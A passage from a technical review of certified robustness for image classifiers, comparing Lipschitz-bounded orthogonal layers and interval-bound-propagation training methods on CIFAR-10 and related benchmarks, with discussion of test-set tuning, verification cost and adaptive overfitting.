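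Multiplying all the scores by ten does not increase the certified radius, because it also multiplies L by ten. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet classified it with a margin of 10.2, yet a change of length 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

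Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. The simplest way is to divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer stretches any input, but this can weaken signals in other directions. If a layer stretches one direction by 4 and leaves another unchanged, the factors after division are 1 and 0.25. Ten such layers in a row would shrink signals in the second direction by a factor of about a million, so the network could hardly use them to build a margin.

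An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every input, so its weight matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I. A stack of these layers also preserves length, so its Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact.

ReLU, the usual activation function, can shorten a vector because it replaces negative values with zero. Most of these networks instead use MaxMin, which preserves length by sorting values in pairs, so (−3, 2) becomes (2, −3). They also omit batch normalisation because it rescales the signals.

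### The Cayley transform

Ordinary gradient steps would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, avoid this by letting training adjust an unrestricted matrix B, from which the program computes an orthogonal one:

A = B − Bᵀ

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The first line makes A skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The second line is the Cayley transform. The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary or zero, so I + A cannot have an eigenvalue of zero. To see that Q is orthogonal, transpose it and use Aᵀ = −A:

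QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I

The last step works because I + A and I − A give the same product in either order. If A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It maps the vector (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, are harder to make orthogonal. A layer with 64 channels of 32×32 values corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows, which is too large to invert at every training step. Trockman and Kolter use a Fourier transform to split the layer into 1,024 separate 64×64 matrices, one for each frequency, then apply the Cayley transform to each and convert the result back. In their measurements, finished layers that did not reduce the number of channels changed the length of random inputs by less than one part in 100,000.

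### A gain of 0.87 points

Trockman and Kolter tested their layer in KWLarge, a convolutional network with about two million parameters from earlier work on certificates. All their robustness experiments used CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation. For each combination of network and layer, they tried five learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test images. They used a piecewise triangular learning-rate schedule, which they credit to the top DAWNBench entries. It performed best of the schedules they tried. The loss penalised any training image whose margin was too small to certify a radius of 0.5, about three and a half times the radius used in testing.

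The main rival was BCOP, an orthogonal layer from 2019 that assembles each filter from smaller orthogonal matrices. RKO, a cheaper method, orthogonalises a rearranged version of the filter, which keeps the layer's constant at or below 1 but does not make the layer orthogonal. The figures are averages over five runs at a radius of 36/255:

| Layer | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks |
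|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33% | 59.16% | 65.13% |
| Cayley, with L = 0.85 | 74.35% | 59.99% | 65.00% |
| BCOP | 75.11% | 58.29% | 64.62% |
| RKO | 74.47% | 57.50% | 66.10% |

The Cayley layer certified 0.87 points more than BCOP, or 87 of the 10,000 test images. Its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.36 points over the five runs. If BCOP's varied as much, the standard error of the difference is 0.36 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.23 points, so the gain is nearly four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to luck in training. The 0.22-point lead in clean accuracy is smaller than its standard error of 0.25, which matters because Trockman and Kolter wanted to call a layer better only if it improved both figures. A layer that improved only one might just strike a different balance between clean and certified accuracy.

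So the experiment supports a narrow claim: in this network, with this recipe and at this radius, the Cayley layer certifies slightly more images. The five runs show how much the result varies when the recipe stays the same, which says nothing about other recipes. Other results in the paper suggest that the recipe matters at least as much as the layer:

- Limiting the whole network to L = 0.85 instead of 1 raised certified accuracy by 0.83 points, almost as much as replacing BCOP with Cayley, and lowered clean accuracy by one point.
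- With three times the width and larger filters, Cayley reached 61.13% and BCOP 60.55%, a gap of 0.58 points.
- Normalising the input images, which is standard practice in ordinary training, multiplies the network's Lipschitz bound by about four. Cayley networks trained this way had a clean accuracy of 79.87% but a certified accuracy of only 38.67%.

The layers also rank differently under attack. RKO has the lowest certified accuracy in the table but the highest accuracy under attack, so the tests do not show whether it is more or less robust than Cayley. After adjusting the Lipschitz constants, Trockman and Kolter were "surprised by the similarity between the four top-performing methods". They suspected that precise control over these constants might matter more than orthogonality.

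Speed was a stronger reason to use the Cayley layer in this network. At triple width, an epoch took 32 seconds with Cayley and 136 seconds with BCOP. But in a wide ResNet, Cayley took about twice as long as BCOP.

At a radius as small as 36/255, a network with ordinary convolutions does fairly well under attack. Replacing ordinary convolutions with Cayley convolutions in a nine-layer ResNet raised accuracy under attack from 68.20% to 71.17% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.22% to 81.70%.

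### Equal training time

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of layer in the same network design, with the same loss, optimiser and training time on one GPU. An equal number of epochs would have favoured the slow layers by giving them more training time. In two hours, a medium-sized network completed 522 epochs with the fastest layer, 70 with Cayley and 11 with the slowest.

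They chose the learning rate and weight decay by a random search of 16 runs for each layer and network size, using a tenth of the training images as a validation set. The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) gives the schedule as the single rise and fall of Smith and Topin, so this comparison also relied on a schedule from research on fast training. After 24 hours of training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was:

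| Layer | 1.6 million parameters | 6 million | 25 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.3% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| CPL | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 63.4% | 64.6% | 58.7% | too large for the GPU |
| SLL | 61.0% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| AOL | 59.1% | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | 58.5% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Cayley | 59.5% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

(BCOP networks have somewhat fewer parameters than the column headings indicate.)

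Cayley beat BCOP by 1.0 point in the smallest network, which is close in size to KWLarge, so Trockman and Kolter's result holds under conditions like their own. BCOP led by 1.4 points in the largest network. Both methods ranked near the bottom, and the best SOC network's certified accuracy was about five points higher than that of the best Cayley or BCOP network.

Prach and colleagues think how the layers behave at the start of training explains much of the ranking. SOC, CPL and SLL add a correction to their input, as the residual blocks in a ResNet do. AOL and LOT leave their input unchanged when training begins. BCOP and Cayley do neither, and alternating them with MaxMin may remove most of the differences between images early in training.

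The experiments showed no sign that layers which shrink their inputs suffer from vanishing gradients, a common argument for using orthogonal layers instead. CPL shrinks its inputs and came second. Slow training did not explain the ranking either, since SOC and LOT both train fairly slowly and did well.

The order changed again on larger images. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, which Prach and colleagues cropped to 256×256 pixels. CPL had the best certified accuracy, at 82.4%, followed by BCOP at 80.1%. SOC, the best layer on CIFAR-10, reached 78.4%, and Cayley was last of the six layers tested, at 75.8%. The radius was still 36/255, which allows a much weaker attack on an image of this size. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.08 of a brightness level, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

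### When the program is wrong

The certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, but a program calculates L with rounded numbers and often approximates it. If the program underestimates L, it certifies too large a radius, and certified accuracy can be too high.

The power method, a common way to estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too low. If each of ten layers had a true stretch factor of 1.05 but an estimated factor of 1, the certified radius would be 63% too large (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

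Such errors have occurred in published code. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the code for GloRo, a 2021 Lipschitz method, that found flaws an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that radius. Prach and colleagues left a layer called ECO out of their main comparison because its published code did not keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. They noticed because the outputs for a batch of images spread further apart from layer to layer, which cannot happen if every layer's constant is at most 1.

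Layers that rely on long calculations are more exposed to such errors. SOC sums an infinite series, which the program cuts off after five terms in training and twelve in use. LOT uses repeated approximation, and certain starting weights can make it lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic. The Cayley transform needs a single matrix inversion, and an error of one part in 100,000 per layer would change the certified radius by only about 0.01% over ten layers. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in a library with tests for each, which should make mistakes easier to find.

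### Sixteen points from a new recipe

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compared seven layers under a much heavier recipe. They used LiResNet, a newer network design for Lipschitz-bounded networks, and trained for 800 epochs with a cosine schedule. They also added four million images from a diffusion model, with three generated images for each real one in every batch. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

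| Layer | Parameters | Convolutional layers in the main part | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO (their own) | 68 million | 12 | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| SOC | 83 million | 12 | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 83 million | 12 | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| Cayley | 68 million | 6 | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| SLL | 83 million | 12 | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| Cholesky | 68 million | 6 | 76.6% | 53.3% |
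| LOT | 59 million | 2 | 76.4% | 52.2% |

All seven layer types are within two points of each other in certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The networks differ in depth because Lai and colleagues had limited memory and used fewer layers of the types that need more of it. LOT led at the two smaller sizes in Prach's comparison but came last here, with only two layers. Lai and colleagues did not test BCOP.

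Lai and colleagues quote 61.4% for the older Cayley network, with 21 million parameters. The figure probably comes from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which retrained Trockman and Kolter's network at triple width. The 77.7% result is 16.3 points higher with the same kind of layer, an increase almost nineteen times Cayley's original gain over BCOP.

Several things changed at once between the two networks. Lai and colleagues never trained the Cayley layer in the new design without generated images, so the shares have to come from experiments with related networks. BRONet in this table is their own network, similar to LiResNet but with BRO layers:

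| Change | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images, LiResNet | 69.8% → 78.1% | 8.3 points |
| Generated images, BRONet with the new loss | 70.6% → 78.3% | 7.7 points |
| BRONet from 37 to 68 million parameters | 68.9% → 70.2% | 1.3 points |
| New loss, BRONet without generated images | 70.2% → 70.6% | 0.4 points |
| New loss, LiResNet with generated images | 78.1% → 78.1% | 0.0 points |
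| BRO in place of Cayley, with generated images | 77.7% → 78.3% | 0.6 points |

Generated images account for about eight of the sixteen points. This is an imprecise estimate because Lai and colleagues also removed weight decay and raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 when they added the images, which may have affected the gain. However, Brau and colleagues report that other Lipschitz-bounded networks have also gained up to eight points from generated data.

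The other eight points come from the network design, the longer training, the loss and the model size together, and the experiments do not fully separate their effects. Size alone probably contributed little. When Trockman and Kolter widened their network from three to eight times its original width, certified accuracy stayed at about 61%, though they thought the wider networks might need more epochs. In Prach's comparison, the largest Cayley network did worse than the two medium-sized ones.

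Published results also suggest that training data matter more than network size. The technical appendix lists a LOT network with five million parameters that reached 69.1% when trained with generated images. A CPL network nearly fifty times as large reached 64.4% without them.

LiResNet's design may have helped Cayley in particular. It adds an identity term to the convolutions, so each layer starts out passing its input through almost unchanged. Prach and colleagues thought the Cayley layer lacked this property. The explanation would fit Cayley's move from last place in their comparison to fourth in Lai's.

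*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best Lipschitz-bounded networks tend to underfit, fitting even their training images poorly. A short schedule can protect PGD training from robust overfitting, but this doesn't help a network that underfits. The DAWNBench schedule may therefore have worsened the early Lipschitz results, although nobody has tested it separately from the other changes.

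More images will not raise certified accuracy indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a study on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points. Lai's four million generated images made the training set 81 times as large, which is more than six doublings, but added only about eight points. Part of the reason may be that a quarter of every batch still came from the same 50,000 real images.

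The best layer or network also depends on the radius. When trained without generated images, LiResNet has higher certified accuracy than a large AOL network at 36/255 (69.8% to 64.0%) but lower at 108/255 (42.9% to 49.0%). Lai and colleagues ran ℓ∞ attacks on their larger BRONet, also trained without generated images, and its accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255, the usual radius for adversarial training.

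Differences between methods can also be larger on harder datasets. With generated images, BRONet and the new loss together improved on LiResNet by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on ImageNet, so someone who tested them only on CIFAR-10 might reasonably have dropped both.

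## Certified training with interval bounds when every method is tuned equally

Lipschitz bounds suit ℓ2 attacks, but most research on certified training against ℓ∞ attacks uses interval bound propagation (IBP). Researchers have extended the 2018 IBP method many times, usually testing on CIFAR-10. As in adversarial training, they often compared a new method with scores others had obtained with a different training recipe. Two groups have since retrained models with the main methods, tuning each method equally.

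### Intervals through a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let the margin between the correct class and the wrong one be h₁ − h₂. Here it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If an attacker may move each input by up to 0.1, IBP works through the network as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
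2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The margin is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The bound is positive, so no allowed change can alter the answer. The true minimum margin is higher, at 0.4, because h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂ when both units are active. IBP gets a lower figure because it pairs the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7. At a radius of 0.2, h₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1.3 and h₂ from 0 to 0.7, so the bound is −0.2 and IBP cannot certify the input, although the true minimum margin is still 0.2.

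In a full-sized layer with weights W and biases b, the program tracks the centre μ and half-width r of each interval:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. At a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost at about two forward passes through the network. For a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD.

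To train with these bounds, the program builds a list of worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The loss is then

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training on this loss produces networks for which the crude bounds are nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of test images for the network that Gowal and colleagues trained, and a much slower exact solver certified 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver certified 50.02%.

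### Warm-up and ramp-up

IBP training fails if it starts at the full radius, and the formula for r shows why. Suppose a unit has 576 inputs (a 3×3 filter over 64 channels) and its weights have an average size of 0.04. Intervals become 576 × 0.04 ≈ 23 times wider in one layer, while the signals stay about the same size because positive and negative terms mostly cancel (√576 × 0.04 ≈ 1). After a few such layers, the worst-case scores of an untrained network are so extreme that the loss is of little use for training.

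Researchers therefore begin with a warm-up, a short period of ordinary training, followed by a ramp-up, in which the radius rises slowly from zero to its target. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, used this schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Epochs | Radius | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (warm-up) | 0 | Constant |
| 2–81 (ramp-up) | Rises to the target | Constant |
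| 82–160 | Full | Cut fivefold after epochs 120 and 140 |

At 8/255 the run lasted 260 epochs, and the ramp-up took up half of them. The ramp-up changes the task from classifying clean images to classifying them under increasingly large attacks, so that training works at all. A DAWNBench schedule instead changes the learning rate so that the network reaches a target accuracy sooner. The word "warm-up" can mislead here, because in DAWNBench entries it meant a gradual rise in the learning rate.

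In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals narrow and penalising intervals that grow too fast. Later papers use their version of IBP as the baseline.

### CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses IBP for the hidden layers but calculates the final bound with straight lines that lie above or below each ReLU. In the small network at a radius of 0.2, the line 0.875(x₁ − x₂) + 0.0875 lies on or above h₂ everywhere in the allowed range. The margin is therefore at least

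(x₁ + x₂) − 0.875(x₁ − x₂) − 0.0875 = 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875

which is 0.15 at worst, when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1. CROWN-IBP can certify this prediction and IBP cannot, because the lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x₁. Tighter bounds often make training worse, however. Mao and colleagues cite work that blames a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise.

SABR, from 2023, first runs a PGD attack to find a damaging image within the radius, then applies IBP to a small box around that image. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, blends two losses:

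(1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (loss on IBP's worst-case scores)

Setting α = 0 gives PGD training, and setting α = 1 gives pure IBP training. The values used were α = 0.004 for a perturbation radius of 2/255 and α = 0.5 for 8/255.

Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. The strongest verifiers use branch and bound, which splits an uncertain ReLU into its two linear pieces. In the small network, if x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ < x₂, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Each case is easy to check, but the number of cases can double with every uncertain ReLU, so ten uncertain ReLUs can produce 1,024 cases.

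### One codebase for every method

Mao and colleagues built their benchmark to remove the differences in schedules, verifiers and time limits between papers. They put the main methods into one codebase and used each to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7. Every method got the same number of epochs on a given benchmark and its own search over a grid of settings. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed as follows:

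| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retrained | 8/255, published | 8/255, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

When every method was retrained with equal tuning, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points at 2/255 and from 0.47 to 0.13 points at 8/255. At 2/255, the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gained about three points each, and the two newer ones gained about one each. IBP's certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99% depending on the strength of a penalty on the size of the weights.

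The remaining gap at 8/255 is 13 test images. When Mao and colleagues trained each method three times, IBP averaged 34.99% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore √((0.28² + 0.18²)/3) ≈ 0.19 points, so the 0.24-point lead could easily be due to chance. At 2/255, chance is a very unlikely explanation because the average lead was 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.45.

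Certified accuracy alone gives an incomplete comparison, though. The table leaves out clean accuracy, which at 8/255 was 54.28% for the retrained MTL-IBP network and 48.51% for the IBP network. Some of the improvements in the table also came with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy and lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as a bonus, and someone with other priorities would have chosen different settings.

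### Comparing whole trade-offs

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that each method can reach. They argue that comparing single networks is the wrong approach because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network dominates. Here are six of the networks they trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

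| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | SABR | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| B | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| C | MTL-IBP | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| D | SABR | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| E | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| F | MTL-IBP | 79.10% | 64.61% |

B dominates C, since it is better on both measures. Nothing dominates the other five, so they form the Pareto front of this small set. Each of these five has lower clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy than the one above it in the table.

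MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, by 0.12 points, while SABR has the highest clean accuracy and the highest sum of the two. In the original papers, MTL-IBP was better on both measures, with 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, compared with 79.24% and 62.84% for SABR. Network B, trained with SABR, beats both published results.

Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per method and benchmark, in three searches of 100, to find the fronts. Each trial trained a network with one combination of settings, including the learning rate, optimiser, training radius, and warm-up and ramp-up lengths. An optimisation program used the results so far to choose the next combination. It scored networks with fast verifiers, and the researchers ran the slow verifier only on a selection of the best.

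### What the search found

The table compares networks from these searches with the published results they most resemble. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, after 300 trials | 8/255, published | 8/255, after 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
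| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 |

The older methods improved most. Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at 2/255. The network in the table gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 5.9 of certified accuracy, which cut SABR's lead in certified accuracy from 8.9 to 4.3 points. Part of that gain comes from a newer architecture, because the published CROWN-IBP result predates CNN7 with batch normalisation. But a similar network from the search beat the CROWN-IBP network that Mao and colleagues had tuned on CNN7 by 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 of certified accuracy.

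Two careful tuning efforts could differ this much because they searched different settings. Mao and colleagues' grid gave the loss on clean images at most 30% of the weight. In the CROWN-IBP network that beat theirs, the clean loss still had more than 60% of the weight at the end of the ramp-up. Gowal's original method had also given clean images a large share, but later researchers dropped this, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that they should not have. The newer search also left out a shortcut that reduces the computation needed to train CROWN-IBP, which may explain some of the difference.

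Certified accuracy at 8/255 has improved little, gaining less than four points in eight years of work on these methods. Gowal's exact solver certified 32.04% in 2018, and the highest certified accuracy in the search was 35.74% with MTL-IBP and 35.35% with IBP. The difference between those two results is smaller than the half-point that Kaulen and colleagues require before they call a result an improvement. All four methods contribute networks to the combined Pareto front.

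The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six of their certified networks at 8/255 and found 5,206 test images that none could certify. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be 766. A different architecture may improve certified accuracy at this radius more than another change to the loss. De Palma and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84% at 8/255 for SortNet, a 2022 network designed to be robust to ℓ∞ changes. At 2/255, SortNet does much worse than SABR and MTL-IBP.

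Progress at small radii was larger than the literature had reported. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined front, and the best networks have higher clean accuracy than any previously reported. The improvement over published results is greater on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64×64 images in 200 classes. At a radius of 1/255, SABR's published result was 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy, while the search found a SABR network with 40.61% and 28.86%. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet also grew, from 8.2 points in the published results to 8.9 between the best networks in the search. On CIFAR-10 that lead is 8.6 points, still below the 10.4 in the original papers, so the larger progress there is in the accuracy of the best methods rather than their lead over IBP.

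The best schedule also depends on the dataset. SABR did better with longer ramp-ups on CIFAR-10 and with shorter ones on Tiny-ImageNet, so a ramp-up length tuned on CIFAR-10 would have been too long for Tiny-ImageNet.

### Tuning on the test images

For all the results above, researchers chose settings based on their scores on the same images used for the final evaluation. De Palma and colleagues call this "seemingly standard practice" and follow it to keep their results comparable. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study, but they call it clearly problematic and tested its effect.

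They repeated the searches on CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training images held out, chose settings by their scores on those images, and evaluated the networks on the test set. The front from test-set tuning dominated the front from held-out tuning for every method at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

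Some overestimate is certain, for the same reason as when researchers choose checkpoints on the test set. Suppose 50 of the 300 combinations are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest score will exceed the true level by about 2.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7 points. Kaulen and colleagues saw this kind of luck when they retrained the networks on one front with three random seeds each and found that some dominated others on average scores.

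But holding out images also reduces the training set from 50,000 to 40,000. The paper does not say whether the researchers retrained the chosen settings on all 50,000. If they did not, part of the difference is due to the smaller training set and is unrelated to the test set. Brau and colleagues cite a gain of five points per doubling of the training set. At that rate, training on all 50,000 images would add 5 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 1.6 points of certified accuracy. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from research on Lipschitz-bounded networks, but it is larger than the 0.7 points from luck.

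De Palma and colleagues avoided the problem in one experiment. They also held out 20% of the training images to choose α, and then retrained on the full training set. Accuracy was close to what they had obtained by tuning on the test images. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network had 79.26% clean and 63.33% certified accuracy, compared with 80.11% and 63.24% when tuned on the test images. For CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, both figures fell by less than 0.2 points.

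This experiment probably understates the effect of test-set tuning. The researchers chose α from only five values and took the remaining settings from the earlier runs, which they had already tuned on the test images. A search over a dozen or more settings has many more chances to benefit from luck. Separating the two explanations would require retraining Kaulen's held-out choices on all 50,000 images.

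Luck in the search should affect comparisons between the four methods less than it affects their scores, because each method had 300 tries. Comparisons with older papers are less reliable, because those papers may have tried fewer settings. A gain of half a point over a published score could come from the longer search, but CROWN-IBP's gain of more than five points on both measures is too large to explain that way.

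### The cost of a proof

Kaulen and colleagues allowed their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, verification took an average of 47 seconds per image on a powerful GPU, or about 131 hours for the 10,000 test images. Verifying the ten networks they selected took 1,311 hours, compared with the 237 hours they list for the search, which trained 300 networks.

Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although the paper describes them as more than tenfold. Nearly the same networks performed best under the shorter limit, with slightly lower certified accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

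That would change which methods look best. Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers of increasing cost on their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255:

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

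MTL-IBP ranks first with the slowest verifier and last with the fastest. Its small α preserves more clean accuracy but leaves the intervals wide, so the verifier has to compute tighter bounds. Anyone who needs certificates quickly would do better with IBP, even though it scores much lower in most published comparisons.

Larger images make both training and verification harder. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, the search for MTL-IBP took 1,577 hours. Verification averaged 37 seconds per image, less than on CIFAR-10, but the radius was half as large, and about 60% of the images needed no proof because the networks misclassified them. Full ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, so a similar network would have far more ReLUs to split. Even at 47 seconds per image, verifying one network on the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation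 set would take one GPU 27 days.

Slow verification also limits which settings researchers can try. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels but relied on IBP's own bounds because an exact solver was too slow. On the same kind of images, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, more than ten times the value they had used for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They suspect smaller values would have given better networks.

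## What the CIFAR-10 test set can still reveal

Researchers have ranked networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009, so methods may by now suit these images better than others of the same kind. This risk already came up when researchers tuned certified training on the test images. An attack may also alter some images so much that their labels are no longer correct, in which case even an ideal network would score below 100%.

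### New test images for CIFAR-10

Adaptive overfitting happens when a field gradually fits its methods to one test set. It can happen even if nobody trains on the test images. If researchers try a thousand designs and keep the ones with the highest scores, some of those designs will have scored higher partly because of quirks in the 10,000 test images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 unused images from 80 Million Tiny Images, kept the original mix of search terms within each class, and had two of the authors do the work of the student labellers. For ImageNet they collected 10,000 photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then tested networks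 from a decade of research on both. These are some of the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Original images | New images | Drop | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with learned augmentation | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 1, 1 |
| 28-layer wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points | 16, 14 |
| 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points | 23, 24 |
| cuda-convnet, an early network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points | 30, 30 |
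| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 31, 31 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed. Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse of the test set has inflated scores on the old images. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from which images were chosen, and with test sets of this size it is only about one percentage point either way.

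A single network's drop does not show how much of it comes from reuse. But if adaptive overfitting had built up over the years, the newer and higher-scoring networks should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the scores lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Each point gained on the old images was worth 1.69 points on the new ones. On ImageNet it was worth 1.11.

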